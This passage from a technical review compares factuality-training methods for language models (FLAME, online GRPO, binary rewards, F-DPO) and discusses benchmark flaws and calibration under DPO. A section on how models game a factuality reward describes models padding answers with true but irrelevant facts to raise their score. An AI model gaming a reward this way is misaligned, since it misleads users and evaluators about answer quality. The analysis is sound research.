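2. **Preferences.** The tuned model writes several answers to each instruction in a larger set and rates how well each one follows the instruction. The best and worst form a pair. For factual instructions, a separate checker scores the same answers by the share of their facts that Wikipedia supports, and the highest and lowest form a second pair.

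This produced 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, which Lin and colleagues combined for DPO. They dropped factuality pairs whose two answers differed by more than 0.5 on the five-point instruction-following scale, so that the remaining pairs would mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

The table shows how much each part contributes. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred a model's answer to that of the standard model in the second row, using the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The other columns show FActScores on biographies and two sets of factual requests.

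| Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Human | Instruction following | 50.0 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Human and own | None | 29.1 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Human and own | Instruction following | 50.4 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
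| Human and own | Both (FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Training on factuality pairs alone made answers more accurate than the standard model's but less helpful. Training on both kinds of pair made them more accurate and more helpful. In biographies, FLAME reduced the average number of incorrect facts from 35.0 to 28.5 and slightly increased the number of correct ones. Changing the demonstrations alone raised the biography score from 42.3 to 46.3, which was most of FLAME's 5.6-point gain. The pretrained model still scored higher on biographies than any of the tuned versions, reaching 53.1 with five examples in its prompt.

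The factuality labels were also noisy. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found, the ranking correlated only 0.34 with one based on human annotations.

An independent replication supports the gain in accuracy but not the claim that helpfulness is preserved. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the 70B models and measured a biography score of 54.2, above the published 47.9, but a win rate of 37.7%, below the published 51.2%. They had to substitute open reward models for FLAME's unreleased ones and use a different judge, which may account for some of the difference.

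### Scoring answers during training

FLAME generates its preference pairs once, before DPO begins, so as the model changes, the answers in those pairs become less like the ones it would write. In *online* training, the model keeps generating new answers and a program scores them. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to reason at length before giving a long factual answer.

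They first had another model write 7,000 factual questions resembling those of real users. For 3,000 of these, they sampled ten responses from Llama and used the one with the highest VeriScore precision for SFT. They used the other 4,000 questions for both DPO and online training. The DPO data consisted of 3,700 pairs of answers, and the two answers in each pair had to be similar in length.

For online training, Chen and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

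1. The model writes four answers.
2. A program gives each one a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable, with a limit on the size of each change.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

If the four rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, and subtracting it from each reward gives +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

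The reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $T$ is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, as a check on relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format receives −1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, an answer that has 16 supported claims out of 19 and is preferred by the judge receives a reward of $0.80 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.93$.

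VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this purpose. By running many of its steps in parallel, Chen and colleagues reduced the time to less than five seconds. They used the original version, with different underlying models, for the final evaluation on six benchmarks. Win rates are against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Benchmark | Precision, original | Precision, DPO | Precision, online | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, online |
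|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 47.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 32.5 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 30.1 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 35.0 | 52.8 |
| Average | 45.0 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 37.8 | 54.4 |

The two approaches were almost equally precise, but the judge much preferred the online model's answers. Online training may not have caused the difference, because the online run rewarded relevance, while the DPO pairs depended only on precision and length.

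### How models game a factuality reward

Chen and colleagues also trained online with different combinations of the three parts:

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
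| All three, detail 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law, all of which VeriScore counts in the answer's favour.

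The relevance reward largely corrected this. The main model in the benchmark table uses only precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero.

The ablation also suggests that most of the online model's 16.6-point lead over DPO in win rate comes from the relevance reward rather than online training. With precision as its only reward, the online model's win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO's. Adding the relevance reward raised it by another 10.9 points. However, Chen and colleagues did not try DPO on pairs that a judge had also checked for relevance.

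A reward for precision can also encourage short answers, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. That did not happen in the precision-only run, where the number of supported claims rose. Part of the reason may be the extra 1 in the formula's denominator, which, as Amatya and colleagues point out, favours longer answers when precision is equal. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim earns 0.5 and an answer with 30 earns 0.97.

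Amatya and colleagues reran the method with about a tenth of the training and did not reproduce its gains. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8 to 36.9, and the number of supported claims fell. A run that short is not a fair test of the full method, but it suggests that a relevance reward may not be enough to keep answers on topic, since 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points across the methods that gave long answers.

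### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a simpler reward. A program retrieves documents related to the answer, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Adding true claims to a correct answer, such as facts about immigration law, therefore earns no extra reward and creates more opportunities for error.

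Unlike VeriScore, this reward does not penalise claims that the documents do not settle. This makes it safer for the model to include true but obscure facts, but also false claims that no document contradicts.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that the reward preserves the model's other abilities. By the formula behind DPO, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R(y)$ is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. All answers without a detected error have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives two such answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and all erroneous answers a combined probability of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new probabilities are about 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24. The first answer is still twice as likely as the second, so the reward does not favour one style of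 correct answer over another.

Answers can still become shorter. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 5 claims would be free of errors 77% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time, so short answers would become more common. In the paper's experiments, a weak penalty on drift ($\beta = 0.001$) led the model to write brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

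The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. Hallucination rates are the percentage of incorrect claims in long answers and of incorrect answers to short questions, and the last column is the model's score on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
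| Online, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

For long answers, the binary reward was only slightly more effective than VeriScore at reducing errors, but it almost entirely avoided the loss of quality. The gap was larger on short questions, partly because a rule gives full reward for "I don't know". In biographies, the model mostly removed false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

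*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that training with an all-or-nothing reward can also remove useful content. An answer received a reward of 1 only if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it, which is stricter than penalising contradictions alone. The study also used a checklist of key points for each question to measure how much of the necessary information an answer covered. On Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the coverage score fell from 0.459 to 0.334. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, coverage fell by more than half.

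Wang and colleagues then made the checklist part of the reward, with a weight of 0.5 on full support, 0.4 on coverage and 0.1 on a judge's preference. Qwen3-4B's coverage score rose to 0.499, but only 27.3% of its answers were fully supported. A reward based on the checklist alone raised coverage to 0.546 but reduced the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%, less than half the untrained model's share.

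## How much more truthful the trained models become

F-DPO made most models more factual on prompts like those in its training data, but had much less effect on an outside set of instructions. Chaduvula and colleagues tested it on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On prompts held out from the training data, the average hallucination rate fell from 22.0% to 11.6%. On AlpacaEval, the set of 805 instructions also used to test FLAME, it fell from 3.5% to 3.1%.

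### Results on held-out prompts

The held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, with the same mix of factual and hallucinated responses. Each model answered them, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers with its lenient prompt, under which a factuality score below 5 out of 10 counts as a hallucination. An answer that scored exactly 5 therefore did not count as one, even though the judge's instructions describe scores of 4 to 5 as "noticeable problems".

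All seven models had already been tuned to follow instructions. "Before" is that starting model:

| Model | Hallucination rate, before | With standard DPO | With F-DPO | Factuality score, before | With F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 7.80 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 5.26 | 7.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 6.95 | 7.60 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 6.40 | 7.00 |
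| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 5.01 | 5.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 8.00 | 8.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.50 | 7.30 |

The rounding of the rates suggests that the test set had 500 prompts. If so, hallucinated answers fell from 212 to 42 for Qwen3-8B and from 36 to 4 for Qwen2.5-14B. Changes that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

F-DPO barely helped Gemma-2-9B, which went from 36 hallucinated answers to 34, and Gemma-2-2B got worse, going from 49 to 58 with a lower factuality score. According to the paper's abstract, F-DPO "consistently improves factuality" relative to both the starting models and standard DPO. The claim holds for all seven models in the comparison with standard DPO, but Gemma-2-2B is an exception in the comparison with the starting models. Chance could easily produce a difference of nine answers, so this result is better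 evidence that F-DPO failed to help Gemma-2-2B than that it did harm.

Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more because they have more knowledge to draw on. Within each family, hallucination rates fell proportionally more in the larger models. But Gemma-2-9B, the second-largest model overall, improved far less than the smallest one. Its low starting rate does not explain the small improvement, since Qwen2.5-14B also started at 7.2% and training removed almost all of its hallucinations.

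### Smaller changes on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval tests whether the improvement carries over to prompts from another source. The same judge graded the answers, and the table shows the hallucination rates:

| Model | Before | With standard DPO | With F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
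| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

On these prompts, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of four models and raised it for three, compared with the starting models. Most of these differences amount to a handful of answers, but Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on the held-out prompts, went from about 14 hallucinated answers to 24. F-DPO had a lower rate than standard DPO in six of the seven models. Here it mostly avoided the harm that standard DPO did, but it didn't make the models much more factual than the starting models.

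Part of the explanation is that most models had little room to improve. A model that hallucinates in 2% of its answers can improve by at most two percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B had more room, and F-DPO cut its hallucination rate by 18%, compared with 31% on the held-out prompts. This suggests that the improvement carried over only partly, although the figures for one small model are uncertain. It would fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that preference training often does little to improve factuality on data unlike the training set.

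The two sets of prompts may also expose different faults. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 42.4% on the held-out prompts and 1.7% on AlpacaEval. It also did far worse on the held-out prompts than Qwen2-7B, an older and slightly smaller model. GPT-4o-mini, which scored helpfulness separately, rated 49.2% of Qwen3-8B's held-out answers inadequate, compared with 4.0% on AlpacaEval. Perhaps many held-out answers were incomplete or badly formatted, and the judge lowered their factuality scores for that reason. If so, F-DPO could have corrected problems with the answers' form as well as false statements.

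Helpfulness scores follow the same pattern as factuality scores. On the held-out prompts, F-DPO raised helpfulness in all seven models, and LLaMA-3-8B's score rose from 5.57 to 7.50 out of 10. On AlpacaEval, no model's score changed by more than 0.3. These results show no sign of the loss of answer quality that Chen and colleagues found with DPO on factuality pairs.

On the held-out prompts, Qwen3-8B's hallucinations fell sharply and its helpfulness rose from 4.76 to 7.07. On AlpacaEval, its hallucination rate rose slightly and its helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a trade-off in this model between a slight loss of helpfulness and the largest reduction in hallucinations, but those two results come from different tests.

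### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

The third test used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In the paper that introduced it, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, and people were truthful on 94%.

Each question comes with several true and false reference answers. In the multiple-choice tests, the model does not write anything. A program calculates the probability that the model gives to each reference answer and compares them. Let $T$ be the set of true answers, $F$ the set of false ones, $p(a)$ the probability of answer $a$, and $a^*$ the true answer marked as best. *DHI* (2026) defines three scores, which can be written for one question as

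$$\text{MC1} = \mathbb{1}\big[p(a^*) > \max_{b \in F} p(b)\big]$$

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a)}{\sum_{a \in T} p(a) + \sum_{b \in F} p(b)}$$

$$\text{MC3} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{a \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[p(a) > \max_{b \in F} p(b)\big]$$

MC1 measures whether the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that get a higher probability than every false one. Each metric is averaged over all questions to give the benchmark score.

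Suppose the question is what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Reference answer | Status | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It passes through your digestive system. | True, marked as best | 0.04 |
| Your body gets rid of it within days. | True | 0.01 |
| It stays in your stomach for seven years. | False | 0.03 |
| It sticks your insides together. | False | 0.02 |

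The best true answer scores higher than both false ones, so MC1 is 1. The true answers have half of the total probability, so MC2 is 0.5. Only one of the two true answers scores higher than both false ones, so MC3 is 0.5.

### F-DPO's results on TruthfulQA

Chaduvula and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. They tested DPO, F-DPO, plain SFT, and SFT on demonstrations chosen for accuracy ("factual SFT"). BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure how much the wording of the model's written answers overlaps with that of the true reference answers.

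| Training | MC1 | MC3 | MC2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.106 |
| Standard DPO | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.318 | 0.105 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.306 | 0.099 |
| SFT | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.142 |
| Factual SFT | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.383 | 0.155 |
| Factual SFT, then DPO | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.124 |
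| Factual SFT, then F-DPO | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.515 | 0.318 | 0.102 |

F-DPO raised MC1 from 0.500 to 0.585. Chaduvula and colleagues report using 500 questions, so the model answered about 42 more correctly, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Standard DPO lowered MC1 from 0.500 to 0.472, a difference of only 14 questions that chance could explain, though they take it as confirmation that preference training without factual labels is harmful.

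MC1 and MC3 agree to three decimal places in every row, across all seven versions of a model, which is implausible under the standard definitions. A model often ranks one true answer above all the false ones but ranks some paraphrase of it below a false one. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) reports an MC1 of 0.41 and an MC3 of 0.32 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any intervention, and 0.48 and 0.37 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

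The program probably scored only one true answer per question, which would make MC1 and MC3 the same calculation. In the chewing-gum example, removing the second true answer raises MC3 to 1, equal to MC1, and lowers MC2 from 0.50 to 0.44. This would also explain why MC2 is lower than MC1 in every row for F-DPO, whereas both of Sun's untouched models have a higher MC2 than MC1 (0.59 and 0.66). If so, MC3 provides no extra evidence, and the MC2 scores are not comparable with those in other papers. Comparisons within the table are still fair if the same program scored every row.

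A smaller oddity is that the MC1 scores of 0.585, 0.371, 0.393 and 0.561 are not multiples of 0.002, as any score over exactly 500 questions would be. They must come from a different number of questions or from some further averaging.

MC2 rose the most, from 0.357 to 0.531, but it can rise without any change in which answers the model prefers. If a true answer has a probability of 0.04 and a false one 0.02, MC2 is 0.67. If training then doubles the gap between their log probabilities, the true answer goes from twice to four times as probable as the false one, and MC2 rises to 0.80. F-DPO's margin rewards wide gaps, so some of the increase may reflect more extreme probabilities. The rise in MC1 shows that the order of some answers changed too.

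Scores for written answers fell slightly, from 0.106 to 0.099 on BLEU-4 and from 0.315 to 0.306 on ROUGE-L. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise answers. Overlap in wording is a poor measure of truth, since a false statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares all but one word with the correct one. A common version of the test, described in *No One Size Fits All* (2026), therefore subtracts an answer's similarity to the closest false reference from its similarity to the closest true one. The F-DPO results include only the similarity to true answers, so they don't show whether the model wrote more truthful answers to these questions. The MC1 result shows only that the model more often gave the best true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

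### Criticism of TruthfulQA

Some criticism of TruthfulQA concerns a form of the test that F-DPO's evaluation probably did not use. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice items without seeing the questions. One trick is to pick the odd one out, because several of the false answers may be paraphrases of each other.

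The benchmark's creators replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that such tricks work when a model sees all the options together, whereas their original method calculates a probability for each answer separately. They also released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the old version, so the extra options had apparently not been giving away the answer. They concluded that earlier results were probably valid but recommended the new version for future work.

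Clues in the wording of a single answer are a more serious problem for F-DPO. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length and how often it used negations and hedges. Without seeing the question, the classifier told true answers from false ones in the new version with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the most useful clue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also found that the benchmark's true answers tended to be longer and more hedged than the false ones.

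A model could therefore improve its MC1 score by giving more probability to cautious or negative wording in general. F-DPO might encourage this because it trains the model to give less probability to corrupted answers, which had to sound confident. However, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, a negative answer is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so a preference for negation is not purely a way to game the test.

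Namjoo and colleagues showed how such clues can mislead a classifier. They created 131 new pairs in which the false answers had wording typical of true ones and the true answers had wording typical of false ones. They then trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full benchmark picked the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs. Training on a cleaned version, which left out the pairs with the strongest clues, raised this to 45.0%. On 131 naturally worded pairs, the classifiers trained on the full and cleaned versions scored 63.4% and 61.1%. Testing F-DPO on the cleaned version, which has 476 pairs, would show how much of the gain remains when the wording contains fewer clues.

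The same six features also separated true from false answers almost perfectly in HaluEval QA, another benchmark. A model wrote its false answers, which averaged 11.2 words, while the true ones averaged 2.3. False answers written by a model can thus be recognisable by their form, even when the model is supposed to make them plausible.

Other problems affect the level of the scores more than the difference between two versions of one model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and models tend to be more accurate on such items. Qwen2.5-14B had the same pretraining before and after F-DPO, so any memorised answers should help both versions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, and this too applies to every row of the table.

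*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that models' results on individual questions in several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, vary considerably with the form of the prompt. Chaduvula and colleagues give a single score for each version of the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on their prompt.

### How far the judge can be trusted

The held-out and AlpacaEval results depend entirely on grades from GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the training data. If GPT-4o-mini treats a false claim as true, its labels train the model to prefer that claim, and its grades then count the claim as correct. Using different prompts for labelling and grading does not remove this problem, because GPT-4o-mini relies on the same knowledge for both. FactTune, which also used one checker for both tasks, did improve by human ratings, but on medical questions the improvement was smaller than the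 checker measured.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also seems to treat harmful answers as factual errors. Chaduvula and colleagues published two examples from prompts designed to provoke misconduct. In one, a user asks for help breaking the encryption on a government agency's communications. The model trained with standard DPO agreed to help but made almost no factual claims, and the judge scored its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal and unethical actions. The model trained with F-DPO refused and scored 9. In the other, about avoiding lawyers and authorities in a divorce, the judge again gave the compliant answer a 1, citing illegal and unethical behaviour.

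Chaduvula and colleagues present these examples as a sign that factuality training also improves safety. The examples also show that a model can lower its measured hallucination rate by refusing more harmful requests, without making fewer false statements. The size of this effect depends on how many of the held-out prompts were harmful requests, which the paper does not report. If there were many, they could help explain why the models had much higher hallucination rates on the held-out prompts than on AlpacaEval, and why F-DPO had more effect there. Recalculating the rates without them would show how much they contributed.

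The main evidence for the judge is that its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with human annotations on a sample of answers. Chaduvula and colleagues do not give the sample size. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.88 with 50 answers, and from about 0.77 to 0.83 with 500. In either case, the judge's scores would be far from random.

However, a correlation does not show whether 5 is the right cut-off. If the judge scored every answer two points higher than a person would, the correlation would be the same but the hallucination rate would be too low. A correlation also does not rule out that the judge and human raters both confuse factuality with safety, since people might also give harmful answers low scores.

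The judge's rankings of models are more reliable than its estimates of how often they hallucinate, because an error that affects every version of a model equally does not change their order. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores provide some independent support for the ranking, since they compare probabilities and do not involve GPT-4o-mini. But they cover only Qwen2.5-14B, which also had the largest proportional improvement on the held-out prompts.

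### Repeated runs and outside evidence

Chaduvula and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B three times each with DPO and F-DPO, using different random seeds:

| Training | Factuality score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 5.032 ± 0.013 | 41.3% ± 0.7 |
| F-DPO | 5.926 ± 0.037 | 29.2% ± 0.4 |

The ranges are standard errors. The methods differ by about 12 percentage points, many times the variation between runs, so a lucky training run does not explain F-DPO's advantage in this model. Repeating the training does not address errors by the judge, and the standard errors leave out the uncertainty from using only one set of prompts. For a rate near 40% on 500 prompts, that uncertainty is about 2.2 points, still much less than the difference. The result may not extend to the Gemma models, where the changes were far smaller and Chaduvula and colleagues did not repeat the training.

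Chaduvula and colleagues published F-DPO in July 2026, and no other group appears to have replicated it by early December. They compared it with the starting model, SFT and standard DPO, but not with FactTune, FLAME or Mask-DPO, so there is no direct evidence that it works better than these earlier factuality methods. An outside test would be especially useful for the helpfulness results, because when Amatya and colleagues replicated FLAME, they confirmed its gain in accuracy but not that it preserved helpfulness.

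Research by other groups supports part of the argument for F-DPO, that standard DPO can make a model less accurate. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Mistral-7B's accuracy on factual benchmarks was 47.6% after one pass through the preference data, 46.8% after three and 43.8% after eight. The drop between the first and third passes was less than one point, and F-DPO's experiments used three passes.

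*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports larger losses in models that had first learned new facts through further pretraining. Standard DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's overall score from 0.844 to 0.485 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.885 to 0.738. A version of DPO designed to reduce the influence of style, also trained on synthetic factual preferences, raised the scores to 0.890 and 0.982. This suggests that synthetic preference data can improve accuracy when training does not reward style, though it does not confirm F-DPO's results because the two methods use different objectives.

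## What training does to the model's confidence

A model can make fewer mistakes and still become more overconfident. Suppose preference training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and its average confidence from 70% to 99%. It now makes half as many errors, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 19. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check is worse off.

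### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in the bin, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The term $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

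The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, $c_i$, and the outcome, $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model names ten capital cities, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%:

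| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | | 0.15 | 2.25 |

The ECE is 0.15, and the Brier score is 2.25 divided by 10, or 0.225.

A second model gives the same ten answers with 60% confidence in each. Its ECE is 0 because 60% of the answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four mistakes. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's.

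Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.71 and the second's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

All of these measures require a number for confidence. The most direct is *token probability*, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. It works well when the possible answers are few and short. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen option by the total for all valid options. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.06, with the rest on irrelevant tokens, its confidence in "Yes" is 0.9.

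Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, each with a low probability. Xie and colleagues have the model write an answer, then ask it whether that answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence.

Another way to measure confidence is *agreement across samples*, the share of answers that match when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. FactTune's confidence labels use this measure. With ordinary sampling, the share estimates the combined probability of all wordings of an answer.

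*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 70% sure". It can differ from the other two. A model might name Sydney in all 20 samples and still write that it is 60% sure, because that statement is also generated text.

The calibration results below are all based on token probabilities for multiple-choice options, class labels or yes-or-no verdicts, and they may not apply to the other kinds of confidence.

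### Why DPO does not aim at calibration

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model a reason to be calibrated. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, 70% of the training examples have answer A and 30% have answer B. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

When one of two possible answers is correct 70% of the time, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, if the model gives that answer a probability $p$ of 0.7. At $p = 0.99$ the loss rises to 1.39, so training penalizes overconfidence. Xie and colleagues argue that this is why pretraining and SFT promote calibration, as long as the training data resemble the questions the model will face.

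DPO has no such target, because its loss depends only on how two responses have moved relative to each other. Take a reference model that gives "Canberra." a probability of 0.10 and the Sydney sentence 0.02, with Canberra as the chosen response and $\beta$ set to 1. Here are two possible results of training:

| Result | P("Canberra.") | P(Sydney sentence) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra doubles, Sydney halves | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.223 |
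| Canberra halves, Sydney falls to an eighth | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.223 |

The losses are equal because the odds of Canberra against Sydney have quadrupled in both cases. But in the second case, Canberra, the correct response, has become less likely, and almost 0.07 of probability has moved to responses other than these two. Researchers call this fall in the probability of the chosen response *likelihood displacement*.

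DPO can also make a model far more confident in an answer than the split among judges would suggest. If 70% of judges preferred Canberra to Sydney, the loss would be lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)$, the predicted probability that Canberra wins a comparison, equals 0.7. Here $m$ is the separation between the two responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $m$ would have to be about 8.5, which multiplies the model's odds of Canberra against Sydney by almost 4,800.

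Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term *preference collapse* for a model's excessive preference for some responses over others. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

When every judge prefers the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. This happens with factuality labels because the factual answer is always preferred, and F-DPO's margin keeps the gradient that widens the gap strong for longer.

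### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation of where the probability goes. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a simplified model with a single prediction to make, a training step that pushes down answer $y$ changes the scores as follows:

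$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y), \qquad z_y \leftarrow z_y - s\,(1 - p_y)$$

The positive number $s$ is the strength of the step. Every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them rises most.

Suppose a model wrongly favours Sydney as Australia's capital. The table shows its probabilities before training and after three different steps, each with $s = 1$:

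| Answer | Before | Perth pushed down | Sydney pushed down | Perth pushed down, Canberra pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| Canberra | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
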